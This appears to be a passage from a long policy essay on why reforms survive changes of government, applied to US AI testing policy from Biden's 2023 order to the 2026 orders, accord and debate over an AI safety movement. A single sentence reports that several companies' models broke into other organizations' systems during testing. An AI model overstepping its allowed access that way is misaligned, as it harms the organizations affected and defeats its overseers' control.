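A policy can gain public backing after it passes. *Policy feedback* is the process by which a policy changes the politics around it, for example by giving people benefits they will fight to keep. *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (Patashnik and Zelizer, 2013) gives Medicare, the health insurance program for older Americans, as a successful example. After Medicare passed in 1965, President Lyndon Johnson invited leaders of the American Medical Association to the White House, supposedly to talk to reporters about helping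 in Vietnam. When a reporter asked whether doctors would boycott Medicare, Johnson turned to the association's most senior representative and said, "Tell him." The representative promised that doctors would obey the law. Johnson could risk the trick because he expected older people to defend their new benefits and the public to blame any doctor who refused to treat them.

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Eric Patashnik, a political scientist at Brown University, argues that lasting reforms break up the old arrangement of agencies, lobbies and committees around a policy and change the politics that follow. One of his cases is airline deregulation, which Congress passed in 1978. The law closed the board that had set fares and routes, and airlines then rebuilt their businesses around competition, so the old system soon had no agency to run it and few companies still organized for it.

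The Tax Reform Act of 1986, by contrast, unraveled without a hostile party taking over the White House. The act cut tax rates and closed loopholes, but the legislators and lobbyists who traded in loopholes kept their positions. Patashnik and Zelizer point out that President George H. W. Bush, who had been vice president when the act passed, pushed for new corporate tax breaks.

The Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988, which protected older people from very large medical bills, is a clear case of a policy that created enemies. It passed with big majorities from both parties and the support of AARP, the main membership organization for older Americans. Congress made older people fund the new benefits, with the better-off paying most. They had to start paying at once for benefits that would come later, as Patashnik explained to the IBM Center for The Business of Government, and many of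 them protested. Congress repealed most of the law in late 1989, less than a year and a half after it passed. AARP had spoken for older people but misjudged what they would accept.

In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, Patashnik said that polls taken when a law passes are not a very reliable guide to how long it will last. He considers organized groups more important, because they know which policies help or hurt them and keep paying attention after the public has moved on. Policies last longer when consumers or companies have made investments that depend on them and would be costly to reverse. He also thinks it helps if people can see the benefits. His example of a benefit that is hard to see is public health rules that slightly reduce the spread of disease, which may do a great deal of good even though few people know that they personally benefited.

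AI testing has the same problem. If it prevents an attack, the people it protected don't know they benefited, while the companies that bear the costs know exactly what those costs are. *How to sustain reforms* (Kelman, 2008) describes Patashnik's subject as reforms made for the general public without the support of powerful groups, which are the hardest to achieve. A law can also lose the parts that only specialists value. Patashnik notes that the Affordable Care Act, Obama's 2010 health law, kept its ban on charging sick people higher premiums, but Congress repealed several of the measures that economists had considered most important for controlling costs.

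Patashnik and Weaver (2020), in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, want analysts to ask whether a policy is likely to build a supportive constituency, as well as whether it can pass. Experts can work on this question without a mass movement. But policies don't reliably build such support, because opponents can interfere, for example by cutting a policy's budget before it has won any supporters.

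### The carbon trading campaign

Theda Skocpol, a political scientist at Harvard, made one of the best-known cases for organizing voters first. Her 2013 report *Naming the Problem* examined the failed campaign for carbon trading, in which the government limits total emissions and companies buy and sell permits to pollute. Large environmental groups and corporations had worked out the main terms among themselves in a coalition called the US Climate Action Partnership, hoping that business support would bring in enough Republicans. The House passed a bill 219 to 212 in June 2009, but Senate leaders gave up the following summer without holding a vote.

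Skocpol argued that the campaign had paid for lobbying and advertising but had built no strong network in legislators' home districts. Republicans tempted to compromise heard mostly from Tea Party activists, who threatened to defeat them in primaries. Supporters of health reform had organized across the states, and their bill passed in the same Congress.

Her critics thought she had blamed the wrong people. Joe Romm, a prominent climate writer, argued that she was too easy on Obama, who had put health care first and done little to push the climate bill. Other explanations have nothing to do with organizing. Unemployment was close to 10%, the bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, and some Democrats came from coal states. Comparing two bills can't separate these causes.

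The episode is better evidence of how laws pass than of how they last, because carbon trading never took effect and there was nothing to repeal. Skocpol's remedy is more relevant to durability. She wanted the government to return the permit revenue to citizens in equal payments, which would give them a reason to defend the policy.

Canada tried something similar with its carbon charge on fuel, returning most of the revenue to households. Most households got back more than they paid, but the charge was so unpopular that the Liberal Party, which had introduced it, ended it in 2025. Drivers saw the charge every time they bought fuel, and many didn't connect it with the rebate. Paying people is apparently not enough to make them defend a policy if they notice the cost more than the payment.

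### How an order can outlast its author

If a policy can gain defenders after it starts, a president might create them by issuing an executive order, even without a mandate. *Persistent unilateral action* (Foster 2024) models this possibility formally. The model is the best reply to the claim that executive orders don't last because the public never demanded them.

The model has five players: Congress, two successive presidents, and two interest groups. Policy is a point on a line. It starts at 0, and negative numbers are to the left. Group L wants to move policy left and group R wants to move it right.

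Each president's term is one stage of the game, and the moves come in the same order both times:

1. Both groups spend money to influence Congress and the president.
2. Congress decides whether to pass a bill.
3. The president decides whether to sign it.
4. If there is no new law, the president may act alone.

The second president inherits whatever policy the first one left. Foster makes it hard for that policy to survive by assuming that the first president is on the left and faces a Congress on the right, while the second president and Congress are both on the right. A president acting alone can move policy only a limited distance, d, from where it started, while a law can move it any distance.

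Each group's budget has two parts. The first, α (alpha), is its starting strength. The second depends on what the last government did. When policy moves toward what a group wants, its budget grows in proportion to β (beta), because its members earn more money or gain new supporters. The other group's budget shrinks.

Without lobbying, Congress would choose policy c. The groups' spending shifts its choice to c + α_R − α_L. If that policy is further left than an order could reach, Congress passes a law. Otherwise, group L has to settle for an order, normally at −d. In the second stage, the groups spend their new budgets, and the right-wing government chooses again.

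Foster illustrates the model with c = 1, d = 0.5 and α_R = 2. In this version, an order at −0.5 adds β/2 to L's budget and takes β/2 from R's, so second-stage policy ends up at 3 − α_L − β. The table shows the results for some cases.

| L's starting strength (α_L) | Feedback (β) | First president | Policy under the second government | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | Order at −0.5 | 0 | Complete reversal |
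| 3 | 0.25 | Order at −0.5 | −0.25 | Half of the change remains |
| 3 | 1 | Order at −0.5 | −1 | Policy moves further left |
| 2 | 1 | Order at −0.5 | 0 | Complete reversal |
| 4 | 0.25 | Law at −1 | −1.5 | Policy moves further left |

Foster counts a policy as persistent only if it moves further in L's direction, so the case where half the policy remains doesn't qualify. If group L starts with a strength of 3, feedback (β) must be above 0.5 for the policy to persist. A weaker group needs more feedback, and without any, an order never persists.

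In the model, laws always persist, even though they have no legal protection against repeal. Only a strong group can get a law through a hostile Congress, and that group is still strong when the next government arrives. A weak group gets an executive order that it can't later defend. Laws therefore outlast orders because of who obtained them, which is a *selection effect*. If so, measures without organized support would tend to fall, as the critics say, but not because of how a president adopted them. A strong constituency that formed after a policy was adopted would protect it just as well as one that had demanded it.

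Foster's real-world example is cannabis. Federal law banned it, but Obama's Justice Department issued memos telling prosecutors to leave most state-approved sales alone. Legal sellers in Colorado and elsewhere began to make money, pay taxes and hire lobbyists. In January 2018 Trump's attorney general, Jeff Sessions, rescinded the memos. Cory Gardner, a Republican senator from Colorado who had not favored legalization in 2012, responded by blocking about 20 Justice Department nominees for three months, until he got a promise that the department would leave his state's industry alone. Two years after Sessions rescinded the memos, federal prosecutors had still not visibly resumed enforcement. In the repeal calculation, the memos had made R too large for Sessions.

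The example is weaker evidence for making policy without the public than it first appears, because Colorado's voters had legalized recreational cannabis themselves in a 2012 ballot measure. Obama's officials were protecting that decision, and Gardner was defending his state's voters as well as its businesses. DACA, which Foster also cites, is a better example because it began inside the executive branch, but young immigrants had campaigned for it before Obama acted.

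The model also can't predict which orders will produce strong feedback. Foster infers a large β for cannabis from what happened afterwards. Feedback could even be negative if an order provokes its opponents into organizing, and a farsighted group might then prefer no order at all. The model proves that an order can outlast a hostile successor without having had majority support, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

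A policy's survival isn't always good for democracy. Foster notes that a policy may last because people have seen it work and come to like it, or because the groups it enriched can now get around public opinion. A company that sells mandatory AI tests would have reason to defend the mandate even if the tests were useless.

### Who would have defended the 2023 order

In February 2025, a few weeks after Trump revoked the order, Leicht thought that AI safety had none of the usual kinds of political protection. People told pollsters they favored safety rules, but AI safety did not appear when they ranked the issues they cared about. Its opponents could appeal to concerns voters already had, such as jobs, red tape and competition with China.

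AI safety also lacked the backing of a political party. Republicans associated it with Biden, which hurt it when they won. Democrats hadn't campaigned on it, did little to protect Biden's order or the AI Safety Institute, and didn't care enough about it to bring it back if they regained power.

Leicht also doubted that safety policy could pass quietly with votes from both parties, through what political commentators call "Secret Congress". This works for policies that are inexpensive and politically safe, because neither party gains much by fighting over them. Many safety proposals looked expensive or politically risky. But Leicht was writing about the whole agenda, and parts of it, such as the institute's voluntary testing, cost little and survived.

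Leicht traces some of this weakness to an early decision to build an elite movement with little to offer the general public. Expert access had worked in 2023 partly because politicians knew they didn't understand AI and wanted someone to explain it. By 2025 many thought they did, and they could look up which side an adviser had taken in earlier fights. Explaining an issue to an official in private can persuade them to adopt a policy, but it doesn't make repealing that policy politically risky for their successor.

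R was also small in the repeal calculation for the order's reporting duty. Commerce officials answer to the president, hardly anyone relied on the reports enough to sue, and the companies that filed them gained no customers or income by doing so. No Republican senator defended the duty as Gardner had defended cannabis.

Labor and civil rights groups had members and influence, but they had used that influence against harms such as biased algorithms. They may be part of the reason many safeguards against such harms returned in the 2025 memos, though a statute required guidance of that kind anyway.

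One program under the order did benefit people who could speak up for it. The National AI Research Resource pilot gives university researchers computing power and data that they couldn't otherwise afford, some of it donated by technology companies. The pilot outlived the order, and Trump's July 2025 action plan called for building on it. Policy feedback would predict this. But the pilot also suited the new administration's wish to speed up AI research, so G may have been close to zero and the researchers may never have needed to defend the pilot.

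A different design might have given more groups a reason to defend the reporting duty. The order could have required outside testers to check the companies' results, which would have given firms and university laboratories contracts to protect. If the reports had been published, insurers or large customers might have begun to rely on them. But either change would have made the order more burdensome or stretched its legal authority, giving opponents more reason to attack it.

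Policies also need time to gain defenders. Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that programs are most vulnerable in their first ten years and that advocates should try to make them last at least that long. DACA had been running for five years when Trump's first administration tried to end it, and the main cannabis memo had been in force for more than four when Sessions rescinded it. The AI order lasted less than fifteen months.

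## The return of pre-release testing in 2026

On June 2, 2026, 498 days after revoking Biden's AI order, Trump signed an order inviting developers to let the government examine their most powerful models before release. He had promised voters to cancel Biden's order, and there was no national election between the revocation and the new order. Critics who say that measures without a mandate disappear under a new government therefore have to explain why such a similar measure returned under the president who revoked the first.

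### Why the White House changed course

The immediate cause was Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find software security flaws with extraordinary speed and precision. Anthropic gave access only to a small group of partners, including banks and large technology companies. In early May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to act as gatekeeper for the most powerful models. The New York Times had just reported that officials were considering a working group to oversee pre-release testing. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, welcomed the idea as "a recognition that Big Tech cannot self-regulate" (Hardin, *White House working group on AI*, 2026).

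The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. MeriTalk reported that on May 5, 2026, the office, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The new agreements cover testing before and after release. Companies may hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), which lets testers see what a model can do when nothing blocks its answers.

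Trump was due to sign a broader order on May 21, with technology executives present, but called the event off. He told reporters that America was ahead of China and that he wanted nothing to "get in the way of that lead" (Manila Bulletin, 2026). He had reportedly taken calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other industry leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). Twelve days later he signed a narrower version without a ceremony, which cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30 (Semafor, *Trump signs AI order after delay*, 2026).

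Much of the order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals with protecting computer systems against attack. One section sets out how testing should work:

1. Officials develop a classified benchmark for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models".
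2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on counts.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government may choose those partners together, so that they can fix weaknesses in important systems before the model spreads.

The section ends by stating that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or clearance of AI models. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), still listed eliminating Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies" among Trump's achievements.

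### Voluntary testing and compulsory export controls

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and that the company responded by disabling the models for everyone. Violating export controls can carry up to 20 years in prison, so the ban was much harsher than anything in Biden's AI order. Commerce withdrew the controls at the end of June after evaluating the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands, according to a letter quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

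Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. A Commerce Department center tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On July 7, a source described the result as a green light for general release. A White House official rejected that term in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted".

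The official was right about the June order, but OpenAI had other reasons to cooperate. The request became public 13 days after Commerce had in effect taken a competitor's products off the market, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved GPT-5.6. OpenAI would have found it hard to refuse. Fear can't fully explain its cooperation, though, because Axios's source said OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models.

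The export controls also bear on how much the loss of the 2023 order mattered, because they rested on export law that long predated either president's AI order. A government alarmed enough about a model could restrict it without any AI policy, but neither the companies nor the public would know beforehand what would trigger a restriction.

### A regulator that stalled and rules that stayed private

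Companies disliked this uncertainty. Anthropic and OpenAI both thought the government's demands were excessive, and complaints from Silicon Valley led officials to consider a permanent arrangement, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for an AI regulator modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. FINRA is a nongovernmental body funded by the brokerage industry and supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission.

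Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, had published a similar proposal days earlier. Independent technical experts would review models, companies would pay, and government laboratories would help design tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Elon Musk and the heads of Microsoft and OpenAI praised the proposal. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) argued from the history of finance that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. FINRA depends on a 1938 law that lets the Securities and Exchange Commission register and supervise such bodies. An AI equivalent created by executive order would have had no such law unless Congress passed one.

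The administration circulated a draft order for a self-regulatory organization, but the effort had stalled by August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

The White House said it had met the August 1 deadline for the testing framework that the June order called for, but it would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). On August 4, officials presented the framework to leading companies. Most of what the public knows about it comes from unnamed sources, some of whom spoke to Nolan (2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*).

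The framework reportedly covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and present a national security risk, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. Companies should submit models that are nearly ready for launch. Officials from several parts of the administration run the review, and the models stay in high-security environments where the company's employees have limited access. Limiting employee access could matter a good deal, because developers often use a model internally for months before releasing it, and earlier proposals had mostly ignored this use. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, appear to fall outside the framework, even though Chinese open-weight models were among those that most worried officials.

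There is a reasonable argument for keeping the benchmarks secret, since publishing them could help a developer build a model that scores just below the threshold, or reveal to a foreign government what the NSA can measure. The case for hiding the definitions and the list of trusted partners seems weaker. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had welcomed the testing office's survival in 2025, objected that a rulebook known only to technology companies "doesn't work". Thierer, who had also criticized Biden's order, told Nolan that Trump's approach looked "far more arbitrary and burdensome". Although the group and Thierer want very different amounts of regulation, both objected to rules made in secret.

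The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued under the Freedom of Information Act and received 132 pages of records that revealed very little, as the AI researcher Gary Marcus showed in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). The administration later declined to release key documents despite an agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

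### The September accord

By August, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had each disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems during testing. The White House responded on September 29, five weeks before the midterm elections. Trump signed an order making "super intelligence" the government's term for AI, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia separately signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

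The accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the document only "a start".

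The 2026 accord closely resembles the commitments Biden had announced in July 2023. Four companies signed both agreements, which promise outside evaluation but have no legal force. The 2023 signatories meant their promises to last until regulation replaced them, and the 2026 accord refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) had warned that month against letting temporary promises of this kind become "a decade of voluntary commitments".

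### The arrangements compared

| | 2023 order | June 2026 order and framework | September 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| What companies do | Must report large training runs and the results of their own safety tests | May give the government access for up to 30 days | Promise internal controls, outside audits and board oversight |
| Dangers covered | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Cyber capabilities | AI safety in general |
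| Legal force | Binding, under the Defense Production Act | None; the order rules out mandatory licensing | "Morally binding" |
| Penalty for refusing | Under the Act, up to $10,000 or a year in prison | None | None |
| Who tests | Companies; the AI Safety Institute under separate voluntary agreements | Officials from several agencies; the NSA decides which models count | Companies and outside evaluators |
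| What is public | The rules, but not the companies' reports | The order, but not the framework | The accord |
| Who took part in writing it | White House staff, with drafts from RAND; companies, unions and civil rights groups pressed their views | Officials; industry leaders lobbied on the order, and a few large companies saw the framework | Unclear; six companies signed |
| How it can end | A new order | A new order | A company stops complying |

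The institute's tests of unreleased models were also voluntary under Biden. Its agreements with companies continued after his order ended and grew in number, but the 2026 arrangements do not restore the duty to report.

The June order also covers a narrower range of dangers. It does not mention biological weapons or models that evade human control, though the latter had most concerned many of the people who advised on the 2023 order. In practice, officials looked further than the June order required. Quartz (2026) reports that GPT-5.6's abilities in biology were among the things that drew their attention.

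The two periods differ most in secrecy. Under Biden, the computing threshold was public, so anyone could argue that it was too high or too low. In August 2026, a company deciding whether to submit a model had to ask officials what the threshold was, and voters could not find out.

### Did the substance survive?

One interpretation is that testing outlasted the order because the problem, the staff and the expertise remained, so a public mandate mattered less than critics claim. The GPT-5.6 review is the best evidence for this. The June order does not name the Commerce Department's center and gives the department only a consulting role on testing, yet the center did the work when officials wanted a model examined three weeks later. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that the company had made "many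 changes" and called the government's technical capabilities "impressive". Altman had reason to be polite about officials he would deal with again, but a new office could hardly have done the review so quickly.

This supports the claim about expertise more than the claim that the 2023 policy survived. Mythos would have alarmed any administration, and if Commerce had closed its testing office in 2025, the NSA would probably have tested models itself, perhaps more slowly and with less experience of chatbots. Showing that the institute made a difference would require a record of what carried over from 2024. The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI carried over in renegotiated form, but there is no good public evidence on whether the testers and their methods did. The center had a new director, Chris Fall, by May 2026, and the classified part of its work can't be compared with earlier testing.

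The office may also have lost some independence. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that White House officials had recently asked the office's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). An evaluator that answers to the president's staff can keep testing models under the same agreements but become less willing to deliver unwelcome results, and counting its staff or evaluations would not reveal the change.

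Critics correctly describe the testing that returned as voluntary, partly secret and as easy to revoke as before. The June order may be even weaker than Biden's in one respect, since Biden's reporting duty was based on a specific law and the June framework depends on companies' consent. The critics' argument leaves out that the policy was unstable even without a change of government. Between May and September, the same administration prepared to act as a gatekeeper, retreated to voluntary review, imposed export controls and lifted them, drafted plans for a regulator, and finally praised the industry for policing itself.

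The two interpretations are compatible if one is about testing and the other is about the duty to report. Testing was cheap, companies agreed to it and the new government came to want it, so the government had little to gain from ending it. The duty to report lapsed because it had opponents, which gave the government something to gain from ending it. Testing evidently didn't need a mandate to continue, but its return doesn't show whether a mandate could have saved the duty to report.

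Politics also played a part in the return of testing. Bloomberg reported that the plan for a regulator was partly meant to satisfy Wall Street firms worried about cyberattacks. The plan had also reached the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, who usually gets involved in such debates only when they pose a political risk to the president and need coordination across agencies. Voters may therefore have influenced the decision without anyone organizing them. But industry leaders spoke to Trump by telephone before he dropped the May version, and the next version, which he signed, shortened the government's review period by two-thirds. In this case, a form of expert access weakened a safety measure.

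The June order may attract more defenders than its predecessor. It directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including the most powerful models where appropriate. Those institutions exist in every congressional district, and they gained nothing from the 2023 reporting duty. But they would have more reason to defend early access than the tests that precede it.

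AI companies are also possible defenders, at least of clearer rules. After the export controls, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear", as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). OpenAI said that safety frameworks should develop "through democratic institutions", according to San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*. A company that has just lost access to its market for nearly three weeks has a commercial reason to want predictable rules, so its support may be more dependable than a general statement of principle.

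These possible defenders have until January 2029 to organize, when the June order is due to face a new president.

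## What public mobilization does to technical policy

Industry lobbying weakened the testing order that Trump signed in June 2026, and organized voters might have pushed the other way. Opponents of mass campaigns doubt this would have helped. They argue that when a testing rule needs a campaign to pass, the campaign makes the rule worse.

### From specification to slogan

Suppose specialists draft a bill that gives outside evaluators 30 days to test whether each of the most capable new models can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The 30 days start before the developer uses the model internally. Companies object, the bill stalls, and its sponsors appeal to the public for support.

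Most of the people a campaign reaches have never thought about model testing, but they have opinions about AI that they formed over an electricity bill, a layoff or a child's chatbot. Unions, parents' groups and environmental organizations have the members that the policy's sponsors lack, and each will join if the campaign takes up its complaint. The campaign then needs a slogan that all of them can put on a sign, so it uses "Stop unsafe AI," which commits nobody to a particular policy, instead of "Thirty days, internal use included."

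Many measures would fit that slogan, and politicians have reason to pick one that voters will notice. Bans and signing ceremonies get on television, but tests that find flaws before anyone gets hurt don't. The accord that six companies signed in September 2026, five weeks before an election, follows this pattern, since it had a White House announcement but no legal force.

E. E. Schattschneider, an American political scientist, argued in 1960 that the outcome of a conflict depends on who gets drawn into it, so the side that is losing in private has a reason to involve the public. The sponsors of the testing rule would be acting for this reason, and they would have little control over what the public wanted, even if everyone acted in good faith.

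### Leicht's case against a movement

In September 2025, Leicht applied this kind of reasoning to AI safety in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. The campaign group PauseAI was growing, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known people warning that AI could cause human extinction, were about to publish a book for a general audience.

Much of his argument depends on how fast the technical details change. People join a movement for a specific demand and judge it by whether it wins that demand, so a change of course feels like betrayal. But specialists don't yet know which safety policies will turn out to be useful. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, or around a training threshold of 10^25 operations, would have been stuck with an unworkable demand by 2025. The two presidents' orders support his argument. Biden's order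 used a count of arithmetic operations to decide which models mattered, while Trump's June 2026 order used a classified benchmark of cyber abilities, so people who had marched for the first approach would have needed a reason to support the second.

Leicht cites the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different motives behind a single policy. In his view, the campaign could not transfer their support to another issue afterwards. One reader replied that much the same coalition had reassembled within a decade under the same leader, with new demands and a complaint that elites had thwarted the old ones. The reply fairly corrects Leicht on whether movements can change their demands, but it offers little reassurance about the quality of the new ones.

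Campaigners for AI safety also cannot measure their progress, because nobody can observe a fall in the risk of an AI catastrophe. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths. Some apparent victories in AI safety could also make things worse. If companies stopped releasing their most advanced models and used them only internally, a movement might celebrate, although outsiders would then know less about the most dangerous systems.

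For these reasons Leicht expects other causes to take over the movement. Most members would join out of anger at technology companies, fear for jobs or worry about the environment, and those causes have clearer demands. A politician could then satisfy the movement with AI regulation that did nothing about the risks its founders cared about.

Leicht's remaining objections are about reputation. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, after populist conservatives such as Steve Bannon had campaigned against it. Leicht thinks the campaign worked because senators believed the opposition was genuine. If safety donors had organized it, supporters of the moratorium could have called it *astroturf*, meaning a paid imitation of a grassroots campaign. He also expects opponents to blame respectable safety organizations for whatever the most extreme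 protesters do, particularly if both get money from the same donors.

An event in April 2026 came close to what he feared. Police arrested a 20-year-old man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The suspect had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public forum, according to *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. PauseAI condemned the attack. Any damage to safety policy is hard to find, since within weeks the White House was preparing to expand pre-release testing.

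Public attention won the Senate vote, and quiet expert work alone probably would not have. Leicht accepts this, although it makes the vote an awkward example for an opponent of movements. He wants advocates to benefit from public support without manufacturing it, and to work with narrow groups that speak for a real constituency. His model is Encode, a youth organization that has made progress on laws against sexual images of children. He does not say what advocates should do if the public mobilizes about AI without them, which is roughly what happened in 2026.

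### What happens when few people are watching

If public attention makes technical policy worse, the natural alternative is to legislate without it. In 2021 the American writers Simon Bazelon and Matthew Yglesias used the term "Secret Congress" for their thesis that the two parties still pass a lot of important legislation together, mostly on subjects that few voters follow. They argued that once a subject becomes well known, each party has more to gain from fighting than from making a deal. The political scientist Frances Lee had already found a similar pattern in Senate votes from 1981 to 2004. Senators split more along party lines when a president took up an issue, even one with little ideological content, such as space exploration.

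In December 2020, for example, Congress passed a spending law of more than 5,000 pages. One part of it required an 85% cut over 15 years in hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerant gases that warm the climate thousands of times more than the same weight of carbon dioxide. It was one of the most significant American climate laws up to that point, and Trump signed it after keeping his promise to leave the Paris climate agreement.

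One problem for the thesis is that agreement may produce both the silence and the law, since an issue can stay quiet because nobody important objects. The refrigerant law fits this explanation too. American chemical companies had developed substitutes for the old gases and wanted a national schedule for the change.

*Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), by the political scientist Pepper Culpepper, examines the rules on corporate takeovers in Europe and Japan. Voters rarely care about takeover law, and Culpepper found that the managers of large companies usually got the rules they wanted, whichever party governed. Managers knew the subject better than legislators did. They sat on the working groups that drafted the rules, and journalists relied on them to explain what was at stake. The same managers had much less influence over executive pay, which voters did care about.

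Low public attention therefore favors the groups that follow an issue when nobody else does. In AI policy, these include safety experts, who did well in 2023, and the companies, which always follow the issue and have far more money. The secrecy of the August 2026 testing framework is a pure case of quiet politics, since a few large companies knew the rules and the public didn't.

Opponents of mobilization need to compare popular policy with what private bargaining with the regulated companies would produce. They tend to compare it with the careful policy that experts would write, but bargaining distorts that policy too. Public campaigns tend to produce measures that are blunt or aimed at the wrong target, while private bargaining tends to produce measures that the companies can comfortably live with. Which distortion is worse depends on how much the experts' policy would have cost the companies.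 If it would have cost them little, as with voluntary testing, private bargaining may leave it mostly intact.

### The case for bringing in the public

Holly Elmore, who founded the US branch of PauseAI, argued in 2023 that advocates had used only half of the available methods. Lobbying, research and jobs inside government or AI companies all work within the system, and Elmore argued that they work better when people outside it apply pressure. Elmore gave an example from animal welfare, in which the Humane League targeted the meat producer Tyson Foods in social media campaigns while the Good Food Institute celebrated Tyson's investment in a startup that grows meat from cells. In Elmore's view, radical activists can help moderate ones gain access to institutions.

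Elmore also answered the complaint about crude demands by arguing that a campaign tells legislators what the law should achieve, and legislators and specialists work out the wording. A demand for a pause is simple, and Elmore thought it would do little harm if officials misunderstood it, whereas "regulate AI" could mean almost anything. Polls that year found that 58% to 61% of Americans favored a pause on some kinds of AI research, though a replication by another group found 51%. Elmore's main worry was that a politician might adopt the slogan and make the issue partisan.

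Leicht partly accepts the point about radicals. He agrees that research on environmental protest finds they can help moderates, but only when the public sees the two groups as clearly separate. Shared funders and history make that separation difficult in AI safety. Neither side has evidence from AI itself, and the animal welfare comparison is imperfect because a meat company can meet a campaign's demand by buying different eggs, while nobody has such a ready way to meet a demand for safe superintelligence.

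By 2026 the argument had shifted toward coalitions. Transformer described a protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's office that March, which drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. The campaign's demands included a commitment from chief executives to pause if everyone else did too. In a 2025 poll by the organization Seismic, every demographic group ranked extinction last among its concerns about AI. Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, argued that Congress would legislate on AI one way or another, and that the organized groups that showed up would decide what the laws contained. McCoy thought safety advocates should join the people worried about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers, because all of these problems come from a few unaccountable companies having enormous power.

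Transformer also reports Leicht's reply that a movement about everything will drop extinction risk as soon as it has to bargain. McCoy answers that extinction risk will be left out anyway if nobody with votes supports addressing it. Both could be right, because joining a coalition may get safety advocates into the negotiation even if their demand is the one everyone else is most willing to give up.

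Experiments have tested one version of the crowding-out worry, though in the opposite direction. Critics of the AI safety movement have long said that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described its present effects on society, or emphasized its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophes but not less worried about immediate harms, which remained the larger concern throughout.

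So people who become more concerned about one AI danger don't become less concerned about the others. This helps coalitions, because a union member can come to care about weapons risks without caring less about work. But the experiments measured what people felt shortly after reading headlines, not what legislatures do. Legislatures have limited committee time, and their leaders can call in only so many votes, so a bill about data centers can crowd out a bill about model testing even if every voter wants both.

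### The 2026 midterms

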